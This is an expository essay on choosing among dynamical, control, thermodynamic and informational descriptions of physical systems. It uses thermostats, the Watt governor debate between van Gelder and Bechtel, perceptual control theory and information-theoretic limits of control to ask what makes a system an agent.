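# Choosing between informational and dynamical descriptions of systems, and what makes a system an agent

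## One system, several descriptions

A physical system usually has more than one correct description. A physicist can write equations for how the temperature of a heated room changes from minute to minute. A heating engineer can describe the same room as part of a control loop that stays near 20 °C, and an energy auditor can follow the heat from the gas flame out through the walls. Someone repairing the thermostat may care mostly about whether its sensor tracks the room's air temperature. Philosophers of cognitive science, control theorists, physicists and biologists have argued over when one kind of description is better than another. The argument bears on what an agent is (roughly, a thing that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals), because only some kinds of description include goals.

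### Systems, boundaries and states

In its technical sense, the word "system" usually refers to something an investigator has picked out for study rather than to a thing in itself. The physicist J. W. Gibbs, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web, defined a system as any portion of the universe "which we choose to separate in thought from the rest". Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), went further and defined it as a list of variables that the investigator picks.

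Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 cm long. An investigator pulls it 30° to one side, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, 10°, −24°. When the investigator releases it from 10° instead, the next reading is 3°. An angle of 10° can therefore be followed by either −24° or 3°, so nobody can predict the next angle from the current angle alone. Adding the mass of the bob doesn't help, but adding the angular velocity does, because each pair of angle and velocity has only one successor. The pendulum also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, some bacterial contamination and endlessly many other properties, and the investigator's job is to vary the list of variables until their present values determine the next ones.

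A system's state is the set of values at one moment that determines what happens next, given any outside influences. For a room with a thermostat, as for the pendulum, one value is not enough. Suppose the furnace comes on when the room falls to 19 °C and goes off when it reaches 21 °C. A room at 20 °C may be warming or cooling, so the state must include both the temperature and whether the furnace is burning.

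The boundary separates the variables on the list from everything else, which is the environment. An input is a quantity that the environment imposes on the system (MIT OpenCourseWare course notes), and the output is whatever someone measures or observes (IIT Kanpur lecture notes on control). These roles depend on where the boundary is. Room temperature is an input when the system is the thermostat alone, with the switch position as an output, but it is an output when the system is the whole house, with the weather as an input. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also uses a thermostat to argue that several boundaries are plausible and that the hardware doesn't determine which one to use.

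The level of a description depends on how fine its variables are. An enormous number of molecular arrangements can have the same air temperature, so a description of the molecules is at a lower level than a description of the temperature. Descriptions at the same level can still differ in kind. For example, an equation for a room's temperature and an explanation of how the furnace regulates that temperature are different kinds of description, even though they use the same variable.

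### Four descriptions of one thermostat

A dynamical description specifies a system's state variables and the rule by which they change over time. Anyone who knows the rule, the present state and the inputs can work out the later states without knowing what the system is for.

In a control description, a system keeps some variable near a reference value despite disturbances. This adds a standard by which the system can do well or badly.

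A thermodynamic description covers the energy a system exchanges and the entropy it produces. In physics, entropy measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees at large scale. This description is mainly used to show how much energy the system's activity requires and which activities are impossible.

An informational description covers what a system's states indicate about other things and how that affects what the system does. Both parts matter. For example, a thermometer in a locked cupboard indicates the temperature there but affects nothing.

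Household heating shows all four at once. In the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the thermostat receives a desired temperature and the actual room temperature, and works the gas valve of a furnace. The furnace heats the house, and the house loses heat to the outdoors. To put (invented) numbers on this, let it be 0 °C outside with the dial at 20 °C and the switching points at 19 °C and 21 °C. Each hour the house loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors, and the furnace adds 5 °C an hour while it burns. Writing T for room temperature and h for the furnace (1 when burning, 0 when not), the rule is

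dT/dt = −0.1 (T − T_outside) + 5h.

Let the house also lose 200 watts for every degree of difference.

| Description | The heating in those terms | A question it makes easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamical | The state is T and h; T follows the equation, and h flips at 19 °C and 21 °C | When will the furnace next come on? (About an hour after it goes off) |
| Control | The thermostat compares T with a reference of 20 °C and works the furnace to shrink the difference | What happens if someone turns the dial up, or opens a window? |
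| Thermodynamic | At 20 °C the house loses 4 kilowatts, which the furnace must replace; that flow of heat into freezing air produces about 1 joule per kelvin of entropy every second | How much heat will a ten-hour night take? (About 40 kilowatt-hours) |
| Informational | The bend of a metal strip tells whether the air is cold, and the bend decides whether the furnace burns | Why does the room go cold when someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat? |

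The rows of the table don't contradict each other. The physics is the same throughout, and someone with the complete equations could derive that the room hovers around 20 °C and that the walls leak 4 kilowatts. The descriptions differ in how well they explain, predict or guide an intervention, and a description that is good at one of these may be poor at another.

Suppose a lamp warms a thermostat and the room stays cold. An engineer can add a term for the lamp's heat to the dynamical equations and predict the room's temperature. A control description still fits, though awkwardly, because the thermostat now regulates the temperature of its own metal strip very well. In an informational description, the bend of the strip used to carry information about the room and now carries information mostly about the lamp, so the repair is to move the lamp. But that description doesn't help someone predict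 what the night's gas will cost.

### Dennett's stances and Marr's levels

The best-known scheme for choosing among descriptions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer. From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player follows the program step by step, assuming that every part works as designed. This takes much less work, but it fails when the machine breaks down. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as rational, ascribes goals and information to it, and expects the move that best serves those goals. Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching between stances. The same person might take the intentional stance as an opponent,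 the design stance when rewriting the program, and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

An obvious worry is that this lets everything in. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that the lectern's supposed beliefs give no predictive power, since everyone already knew that it would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance toward anything, on this view, but how well the stance then works is an objective fact. (The patterns that make it work are real ones, Dennett held, even for an observer who can predict everything by physics.)

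Dennett counted the thermostat as a minimal case, with perhaps half a dozen "beliefs". These are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sought a stricter test than successful prediction. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. "It wants food" covers just that range of behaviour, and no single chemical explanation does. A simple thermostat looks like a weak case by that test, because one strip of metal explains everything it does.

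The four kinds of description don't correspond neatly to the three stances. Dynamical and thermodynamic descriptions belong to the physical stance. A control description usually belongs to the design stance, with the reference value as the purpose. Informational description is harder to place. Dennett thought that a chess player could make the same predictions by speaking of the computer's "beliefs" or of its "information-store", which puts at least some informational descriptions under the intentional stance. But a physicist can correlate the bend of a metal strip with air temperature without ascribing any rationality to the strip.

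The vision researcher David Marr distinguished levels at which to understand a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules shoppers expect of a bill are the rules of addition; for example, the order of the goods makes no difference, and an item bought and returned costs nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals and starting with the rightmost digits, carrying where necessary. The hardware level covers the gears or transistors. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* describes four nearly independent levels, with a separate one for fitting the algorithm to particular mechanisms, but the version with three became standard. The levels constrain each other only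 loosely, so some facts need explaining at one level and not at another. The after-image of a light bulb is explained by the eye's hardware. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip, few people would accept an explanation that left out the two three-dimensional shapes that the drawing fits.

Abel and colleagues present Marr's levels and Dennett's stances as two arguments for matching the level of abstraction to the subject. Marr, however, wanted answers at all three levels before calling a machine understood, while Dennett's chess player needs only the stance that predicts the next move. Marr's scheme also starts from a machine that processes information, so it offers little help in deciding whether a flame or a thermostat is such a machine.

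### Entropy and mutual information

Informational descriptions need a way to say how much one thing tells about another, and information theory provides it. The entropy of a variable X, in this setting, is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. (The name and the form of the equation match the entropy of thermodynamics, which counts uncertainty over microscopic arrangements.) The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

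I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y.

Take a crude sensor with two states, "cold" and "warm", in a room that is cold on half of the occasions when anyone checks. The sensor is right 90% of the time, whichever is the case. Before looking at it, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. After it shows "cold", the room is cold with probability 0.9 and warm with probability 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

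0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

By symmetry, the figure is the same after "warm", so the sensor carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* gives the same general rule, that the information transmitted is the information at the input minus the loss.

A sensor with 90% accuracy delivers only about 0.53 bits per reading because the observer doesn't know which readings are wrong. MacKay (2003), a textbook on information theory, illustrates this with a disk drive that corrupts 10% of its bits. Storing every bit on many such drives and taking a majority vote would require about sixty drives to reduce the error rate to one in 10¹⁵. Claude Shannon's coding theorem implies that two drives are enough, given clever coding over very long blocks of data, because two drives need to hold only half a bit of data per stored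 bit, which is below the limit of 0.53.

Mutual information does not measure accuracy. A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, since an observer who knows this can reverse every reading. Mutual information also depends on the sensor's surroundings. If a sensor that is right 90% of the time is moved to a house that is cold on only one occasion in ten, the figure falls to about 0.21 bits, although nothing inside the sensor has changed. Nor does mutual information show whether anything uses the reading. In a relevant example from Dennett, a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and knows no English possesses the information in it, but not in the sense that could guide what he does.

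### Six test cases

General claims about description are easy to make and hard to check, so it helps to have some particular systems to try them on.

- A falling stone follows a parabola, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of that path unexplained, while Newtonian physics predicts it directly.
- A candle flame keeps roughly the same form for hours as wax vapour and air pass through it, with no sensor and no reference value.
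- The Watt governor is a pair of weights that a steam engine spins; when the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again.
- The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- A bacterium seeking food swims in straight runs broken by random turns, and it turns less often while the food around it is getting denser.
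- A game-playing neural network, such as the one in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves from the current position, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers under a mechanical description and "it wants to win at Go" under an intentional one.

Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described both as an agent, which pursues goals, and as a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. If both descriptions are true, choosing between them requires some reason other than truth. The first question is what that reason should be, and the second is how the choice affects the concept of an agent. If a thermostat is an agent under one true description and a device under another, then either there is reason to prefer one description when deciding whether it is an agent, or being an agent depends partly on how a system is described.

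## Dynamical description and the Watt governor

The best-known argument for preferring a dynamical description concerns the Watt governor, a device that uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine's speed. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor does this without representing or computing anything. He suggested that minds may be more like the governor than like a digital computer. If so, equations for how quantities change together may be the natural way to describe minds as well as engines.

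### State spaces, attractors and coupling

A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. The state of Ashby's pendulum is an angle and an angular velocity, so its state space is a plane with one of these along each axis. As the pendulum swings, its state traces a path through the plane, called a trajectory. Friction makes the trajectory from any nearby starting point spiral in to the point where the bob hangs still. A state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach is called an attractor.

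Attractors can also be loops. The house in the thermostat example repeatedly warms to 21 °C and cools to 19 °C, and a house that starts at 5 °C or 30 °C soon joins the same cycle.

A parameter is a quantity that affects how the system changes but that the system doesn't affect. The outdoor temperature is a parameter of the house. Changing a parameter usually just shifts an attractor or speeds the system up, but sometimes it changes which attractors exist, which is called a bifurcation. With the numbers used earlier, the furnace can keep the house at most 50 °C warmer than the air outside. At −30 °C outdoors, the house creeps towards 20 °C with the furnace always on, and never reaches the 21 °C at which the furnace would switch off. The bifurcation happens at −29 °C, where a single resting point replaces the loop.

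Scott Kelso and colleagues found a bifurcation in how people wag their two index fingers. At low speeds people can keep the fingers in phase or exactly out of phase. As they speed up, the out-of-phase pattern becomes unstable, until only the in-phase pattern is left. A simple version of the group's equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where φ is the phase difference between the fingers, and the ratio of a to b depends on the speed of wagging. Close to the out-of-phase pattern (φ = 180°), a small deviation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its own size. It therefore dies away while 4b is larger than a, and it grows once 4b is smaller. One variable and two parameters account for the sudden switch, and the equation has no terms for muscles, neurons or instructions from the brain.

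Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, counts two systems as coupled when some of the parameters of each are, or depend on, state variables of the other. An investigator can also treat the pair as one larger system, in which case those parameters become ordinary variables.

### Two ways to govern an engine

Early steam engines drove spinning machinery through a flywheel, and the machinery needed a constant speed. But the load on the engine and the pressure in the boiler varied. Turning a throttle valve corrected the speed by changing how much steam reached the pistons.

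Van Gelder imagined a computational governor that would do this in steps:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the speed wanted.
3. If the two match, go back to the beginning.
4. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, work out how much it should change, and from that work out how far to turn the valve.
5. Turn the valve, then start again.

Wheeler, who worked from a 1992 draft of van Gelder's paper, lists the parts that this device would need, including a speedometer, a pressure meter, calculators for the speed discrepancy and the valve adjustment, something to turn the valve, and an executive that runs everything in the right order. The parts send each other signals that stand for speeds or pressures, so a calculator can work without any contact with the flywheel if it gets the right number. Van Gelder called this kind of organisation homuncular, after the homunculus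 or "little man", because each part is like a clerk with one small job.

The weights in Watt's device are metal balls at the ends of two arms. The arms hang from hinges on a vertical spindle, which the flywheel turns. A linkage partly closes the valve as the arms rise and opens it as they drop.

Nothing in Watt's governor corresponds to the computational governor's list of steps. It doesn't finish measuring before it starts adjusting, because the arms, the valve and the engine all change at once. Van Gelder emphasized this difference in timing. The computational governor's steps have to happen in the right order and fast enough, but otherwise it doesn't matter how long each one takes. The arms of Watt's governor move at rates that depend at every instant on the engine. Van Gelder later contrasted penalty points, which accumulate on a driver's licence over time, with a jazz group's improvisation,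 where the exact timing is essential.

One complaint is that the computational governor is needlessly elaborate, which makes Watt's look better than it should. A simpler one could look up the right valve setting in a table. Wheeler replies that this governor would still measure first, then consult the table, then act, so it would differ from Watt's in the same way.

### The arm equation

James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of governors in 1868. The simplified equation that van Gelder used for the arms is

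d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, and n is a gearing constant, so that nω is the speed of the spindle. The acceleration due to gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and the friction at the hinges is r. The left-hand side is the angular acceleration of the arms. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is gravity pulling the arms down, and the third is friction, without which the arms would keep swinging indefinitely.

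When the arms are at rest relative to the spindle, their velocity and acceleration are both zero, so the first two terms must cancel. Provided the arms aren't hanging straight down, both sides can be divided by sin θ, which leaves

cos θ = g / (l (nω)²).

If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, cos θ is 9.81 / (0.5 × 25), or about 0.785, and the arms settle at about 38°. At 6 radians per second they settle at about 57°. Below about 4.4 radians per second the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, and the arms hang straight down. As the spindle speeds up past that point, hanging straight down becomes unstable and the raised position appears, so the governor has a bifurcation too.

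This calculation treats the engine's speed as a parameter, as it would be if the arms were disconnected from the valve. When they are connected, the arm angle determines the valve setting, which in turn affects the engine's speed. Describing how the speed changes requires a second equation, and van Gelder gave only its general form. The governor and the engine are coupled in Wheeler's sense, because the engine's speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter of the governor, while the arm angle, through the valve, sets a parameter of the engine.

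*Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition* (2022) highlights these two ways of treating speed. Modellers hold speed constant to find where the arms would come to rest, and let it vary to find how the whole system moves. On this view, a dynamical description depends on what the modeller chooses to hold constant, and continuous equations alone do not settle whether it is useful to divide a system into parts or steps.

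### Whether the arm angle stands for the speed

Van Gelder's argument that the governor does not compute runs roughly like this:

- Computation, in the sense that matters for theories of mind, is the manipulation of representations.
- A representation is a state that stands in for something else, and so lets the system behave appropriately towards that thing.
- In the governor, the obvious candidate is the arm angle, which would stand in for the engine's speed.
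- The arm angle does not stand in for the engine's speed.
- So the governor has no representations, and it does not compute.

The governor turns engine speeds into valve openings, and someone could call that analog computation in a looser sense of the word. Wheeler reports that van Gelder did not object to this, since it means little more than that the governor works. Most of the dispute is about whether the arm angle stands in for anything. Van Gelder gave several reasons for denying that it does, and Bechtel replied to each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

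Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and took this as a sign that the notion explains nothing here. Bechtel thought it didn't matter whether the explanations used the word, because someone who didn't understand the governor would first need to be told that the arm angle registers the flywheel's speed. Watt added the arms to turn that speed into an angle, because an angle can work a valve directly and the speed of a flywheel cannot.

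Van Gelder also argued that even a perfect correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, and said that representation also requires a user. On his account, a state represents something when it carries information about that thing for another process, which relies on the information to do its job. In the governor, the user is the valve. The engine, the arms and the valve linkage work on different physical principles (steam pressure against a load, centrifugal force, and mechanical linkage), so Bechtel could treat them as separate components, with the arm angle as the intermediary between the engine and the valve linkage.

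Van Gelder also argued that the correlation between arm angle and speed is imperfect, because it holds only at equilibrium and the governor matters most when it is out of equilibrium. The arm equation shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second. At that instant the arms are still at 38°, the resting angle for the old speed, and a tenth of a second later they have risen by less than 2°. If there is little friction, they will later overshoot 57°, the resting angle for the new speed, and swing back. The same angle can therefore occur at many different speeds.

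Bechtel accepted the lag but denied that it matters, because any effect that represents its cause may lag behind it and misrepresent it to some degree in the meantime. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Bechtel held that a state can represent something even if the two never correlate. For example, if engineers build a radiation alarm and no leak ever occurs, its false alarms still represent leaks.

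The lag argument looks weak even without Millikan's theory. A sensor that is right 90% of the time still carries about half a bit per reading, and an arm angle that trails the speed still narrows down what the speed is likely to be. The arms' motion as a whole determines the speed exactly, because anyone who knew their angle, velocity and acceleration could solve the arm equation for ω (unless the arms were hanging straight down). Van Gelder's point does show that the angle alone, which is all the valve responds to, is not a simple code for the speed.

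Van Gelder thought the deepest reason was the coupling. Arm angle and engine speed each determine how the other changes at every moment, and he thought this relation was too complex to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel held that a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone steering a boat by compass relies on the needle to represent the boat's heading, and uses it to change that heading.

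Bechtel's test for representation is easy to pass, though. The flywheel turns the spindle, and the spindle's speed determines how far the arms rise, so by the same reasoning the spindle's speed represents the flywheel's speed for the arms. It isn't clear why every moving part designed to pass on a variation wouldn't also contain a representation. Bechtel did call the governor's representations very low-level, and thought the governor an uninteresting example of a representational system.

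Calling the arm angle a "representation" of speed can help even someone who already has the equations. Suppose a fault makes the spindle turn at half its proper rate. In the equation, n falls by half, and the engine has to run twice as fast to hold the arms at a given angle. Bechtel's description doesn't give that figure, but it makes the fault easy to understand. The arms now indicate too low a speed, so the valve lets in too much steam. The case resembles the lamp beside the thermostat, where the informational description was mainly useful for finding the fault.

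Bechtel saw a sharper contrast between mechanistic explanations and the explanations that some dynamical models give. A mechanistic explanation describes what each component of a system contributes. Some dynamical models instead show that a behaviour follows from a general law, as when someone derives the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume. Van Gelder had offered the governor as the prime example of a dynamical system, but it also has a good mechanistic explanation. Zednik (2011) likewise found that researchers sometimes use dynamical equations to describe mechanisms, so a dynamical description need not compete with a mechanistic one.

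### From the governor to the mind

Even if van Gelder was right about the governor, a conclusion about people would need much more argument. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agreed that the governor has no representations but objected to almost every use van Gelder made of it.

Van Gelder had suggested that cognitive systems might be more relevantly similar to the governor than to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited memory tape. Eliasmith replied that the governor cannot play the role that the Turing machine does. Mathematicians have proved that Turing machines are equivalent to various other models of computation, so the theory that minds are computers of this kind specifies a definite class of systems. The governor is a finite piece of machinery, and no formal test shows whether another system is "relevantly similar" to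 it. It is also not a building block for models of the mind, as a simulated neuron is, and van Gelder himself had rejected that role for it.

The governor could still serve as an illustration, but Eliasmith thought it illustrated nothing new. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, had long held that a system can perform cognitive tasks without manipulating symbols, and many already described their networks dynamically. They also called their networks computational, in a broader sense than van Gelder's.

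Eliasmith also found an inconsistency. Van Gelder held that representation, computation, working in steps and homuncular organisation normally come together, yet he allowed dynamical models of the mind to contain representations, which might be attractors, trajectories or something more exotic. If so many things can be representations, it is hard to see why the angle of the governor's arms can't be one. This seems to me the most damaging of Eliasmith's objections, because it uses van Gelder's own concession against his example.

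Van Gelder set out the larger claim more carefully in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (1998). He counted a system as dynamical only if the distances between its states make a systematic difference to its behaviour. The governor's arms behave almost the same at 40° as at 41°, but two different symbols on a Turing machine's tape are not nearer to or further from each other in this sense. He chose this narrow definition to meet the objection that the claim is trivial because everything is a dynamical system at some level. Even a digital computer qualifies on a broad definition such as Schoner's (2023), where the present values of the state variables predict their future values. On van Gelder's definition, a computer calculating someone's taxes is dynamical at the level of its circuits but digital at the level of the calculation. His hypothesis is that people are dynamical at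 the highest level that explains each kind of cognitive performance, though Gregory Mulhauser, in a commentary, doubted that there is any single such level.

One of van Gelder's examples is a model of decision-making by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend. As a person's attention shifts, the possible gains and losses from each action get more or less weight. The weighted values build up over time into a preference for each action, and when the preference for one action crosses a threshold, the person chooses it. The model predicts how long people deliberate as well as what they choose.

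The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in another 1998 commentary, used the same model to show what dynamical theories leave out. The model describes how basic quantities such as attention, preference and motivation change, but it doesn't explain how a brain implements them, or why one person's preferences differ from another's. Mitchell thought that dynamical theories in general explain change but neglect the information-processing content of the changing states. Computational theories, by contrast, describe the structure of concepts and beliefs in detail, but usually can't explain what drives a system from one state to the next, or how its symbols arise from anything simpler.

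Mitchell wanted theories that cover both dynamics and computation, and pointed to work on cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that each respond only to their neighbours. In some of these grids, patterns emerge that carry and process information without central control. Van Gelder replied that this research was still exploratory and had not yet produced models of particular cognitive abilities that could be tested against data. He added that once it did, either the dynamics or the computation might turn out to be unimportant.

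Mitchell's criticism also applies to the governor. The arm equation gives the angle at every moment, but it leaves out that the angle is about the engine's speed, which Bechtel's description adds. This omission matters little for a governor, because the engine is always acting on the arms. It would matter more for a person planning next year's holiday, because next year's events can't act on the person now. Bechtel mentions that other philosophers see a need for higher-level representations in long-range planning, and the governor is not evidence against their view.

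The governor shows that a device can do a job that seems to require measuring, calculating and adjusting, without doing any of these as a separate step. It doesn't show which dynamical systems have minds. Van Gelder said that the dynamical hypothesis was about how cognitive agents work, not what makes something cognitive, just as the theory that living things consist of cells doesn't define life. Mitchell proposed that cognitive dynamical systems are those whose states people must interpret in terms of information, but this adds an informational description to the dynamical one.

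The equations also leave out goals. The arm equation has terms for the length of the arms, the friction in their hinges and gravity, but none for the speed the mill needs. The speed the engine holds depends on how the linkage connects the arms to the valve. Someone with the full equations for the governor and the engine could work out which speed the engine returns to after a disturbance, but not that Watt built the device to keep it there.

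## Control description: reference values, feedback and models

A control description specifies which quantity the system keeps steady and at roughly what value, which the governor's equations leave out. In a house with a thermostat, the controlled variable is the room's temperature and the reference value is the 20 °C on the dial. The error is the difference between the two. A disturbance is any outside influence that would change the controlled variable if nothing opposed it, such as a cold front or an open window.

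In closed-loop control, the controller's action depends on a measurement of the system it acts on. The action changes the system, which changes the next measurement, and engineers call this circular influence feedback. The feedback is negative if it makes errors shrink. In open-loop control, the action doesn't depend on any such measurement, as when a timer runs a furnace for 24 minutes of every hour.

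A control description mainly adds to the equations of motion a prediction of what will stay nearly constant when something disturbs the system. With the numbers used earlier, the furnace has to burn about 40% of the time to keep the house near 20 °C when it is freezing outside. If the outdoor temperature then falls to −10 °C, the house would cool to about 10 °C with the timer, but with the thermostat it stays near 20 °C because the furnace burns about 60% of the time instead. Anyone who knows that the thermostat controls the room's temperature can predict that the temperature will stay near 20 °C without knowing how leaky the walls are. But they would need the equations to work out that the furnace can't keep up once it is colder than −29 °C outside.

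### Testing for a controlled variable

Powers (1993) applied control theory to the behaviour of people and animals, calling this perceptual control theory. By his own account, it was still a minority position after forty years. *The Study of Living Control Systems*, which takes the same approach, treats only an organism's nervous system as the controller, so the organism's own muscles are part of the controller's environment.

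An observer can't just ask an animal, or a thermostat, what it is controlling. Powers devised a test that works from the outside:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how much a particular disturbance would change that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the actual change. If it is about as large as predicted, reject the guess.
4. If the change is much smaller, find out what is opposing the disturbance, and check that it comes from the system's own action.
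5. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block the sensor. Control should now fail.
6. If any check fails, revise the guess and start again.

In the cold-front example, the predicted change is a fall of 10 °C and the actual change is close to zero, so "the temperature of the room" passes the third step. The fifth step can improve on that guess by locating the sensor. The earlier lamp example suggests that the controlled variable is really the temperature of the thermostat's metal strip.

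A marble in a bowl also returns to one place after someone pushes it. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) discusses a similar case, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If the water rises, the extra pressure pushes it out faster until the outflow matches the inflow again. This is also negative feedback, so negative feedback alone can't distinguish controllers from simpler systems that settle into a stable state.

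The test distinguishes them, up to a point. If a steady breeze pushes the marble sideways with a force of a tenth of its weight, and the bowl has a radius of curvature of 10 cm, the marble comes to rest about 1 cm from the centre, as expected from gravity and the bowl's shape. This leaves nothing for a controller to explain, so the marble fails the third step. However, the result depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. If the bowl is the system and the marble's position is the variable, the bowl passes the third and fourth steps, because the marble would roll away without the bowl's action. It still fails the fifth, because it has no sensor to block. Covering a thermostat's sensor, by contrast, ends the control without changing the furnace or the walls.

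"Staying put" is also a matter of degree. Weinberger points out that the Watt governor doesn't hold an engine's speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam, but the valve lets in more steam only when the arms hang lower, which happens only when the engine runs more slowly. The slowdown is fairly small, but Weinberger thinks the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the load. Holding the speed exactly at its reference value requires a different design, such as one with an added part that keeps opening or closing the valve until no error remains, then leaves it where it is.

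### How much information control needs

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far any regulator can reduce the number of possible outcomes. Ashby summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety." In the simplest version, a disturbance can take D values, the regulator has R responses, and for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R, so eight disturbances and two responses leave at least four outcomes.

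But having many responses is of little use to a controller that has no information about which one the situation requires. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, brought this information into the limit. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, and let C be the state of the controller, which determines its action. Then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

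The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the system, in bits, that closed-loop control removes. ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the controller and the system, which is zero in open-loop control. Each bit the sensor gathers therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, depends on a simple observation. Once a closed-loop controller has taken its reading, it is just an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possibilities. The reading reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average, and the action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. (For this to work, ΔH_open has to be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, since a fixed action may work unusually well on the narrower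 range.)

Suppose the weather alone would leave an unheated house in one of eight equally likely temperature bands, each 5 °C wide, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A furnace on a timer warms the house by a fixed amount. This shifts all eight bands upwards together, so the uncertainty stays the same and ΔH_open is zero. Suppose we now add a sensor that shows only whether the house is in the upper four bands or the lower four, which is 1 bit. When it shows "lower", the furnace burns 40% of the time and warms the house by 20 °C, or four bands. This moves the lower four bands exactly onto the upper four, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. The bound implies that no other use of the same sensor could leave less. If the sensor were right only 90% of the time, it would provide 0.53 bits, and at least 2.47 bits of uncertainty would remain.

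A controller can also fail to use the information its sensor gathers. Touchette and Lloyd consider a quantity that varies randomly around zero and a sensor with random noise, both following bell curves. If the noise varies as much as the quantity, the sensor gathers half a bit of information about the quantity. A controller that subtracts the whole reading replaces the original variation with noise of the same size, so it removes no uncertainty. If it subtracts half the reading, it removes half a bit of uncertainty, as much as the sensor gathered.

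Since a timer can only shift the eight bands, the bound implies that a thermostat, whatever it is made of, must gather 3 bits about the weather to bring the house into the same band in all eight kinds of weather. Its switch has only two positions, but it can gather the bits gradually by responding repeatedly as the room warms and cools.

Friction and the shape of the bowl bring the marble to the bottom wherever it starts, so all the uncertainty about its position disappears without a measurement, and the whole reduction counts as ΔH_open. In a chaotic system, by contrast, every available action may increase the uncertainty. If each step doubles the range of places where the system might be, Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that a controller needs at least 1 bit per step to stop the range from growing. So the bound supports an informational description of a controller only to the extent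 that the controller reduces uncertainty more than any fixed action could.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's (1970) more famous result seems to go much further. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they argued that regulation requires making a model, so a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must form models of its environment.

The theorem concerns a system whose state S has a fixed probability distribution. A regulator responds to each state with an action R, possibly chosen at random, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so its behavior is a mapping from S to R.

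To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring whichever response leads to the likelier one, so it isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them with no effect on the outcome.

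This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators without such a mapping can be just as successful. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore say that the theorem doesn't show what its title claims, even on its own terms.

A mapping from states to actions, such as "if it is cold, burn; if it is warm, don't", also barely counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping may even assign the same action to every state. If one action leads to the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes that action is optimal, even though its "model" doesn't distinguish between states.

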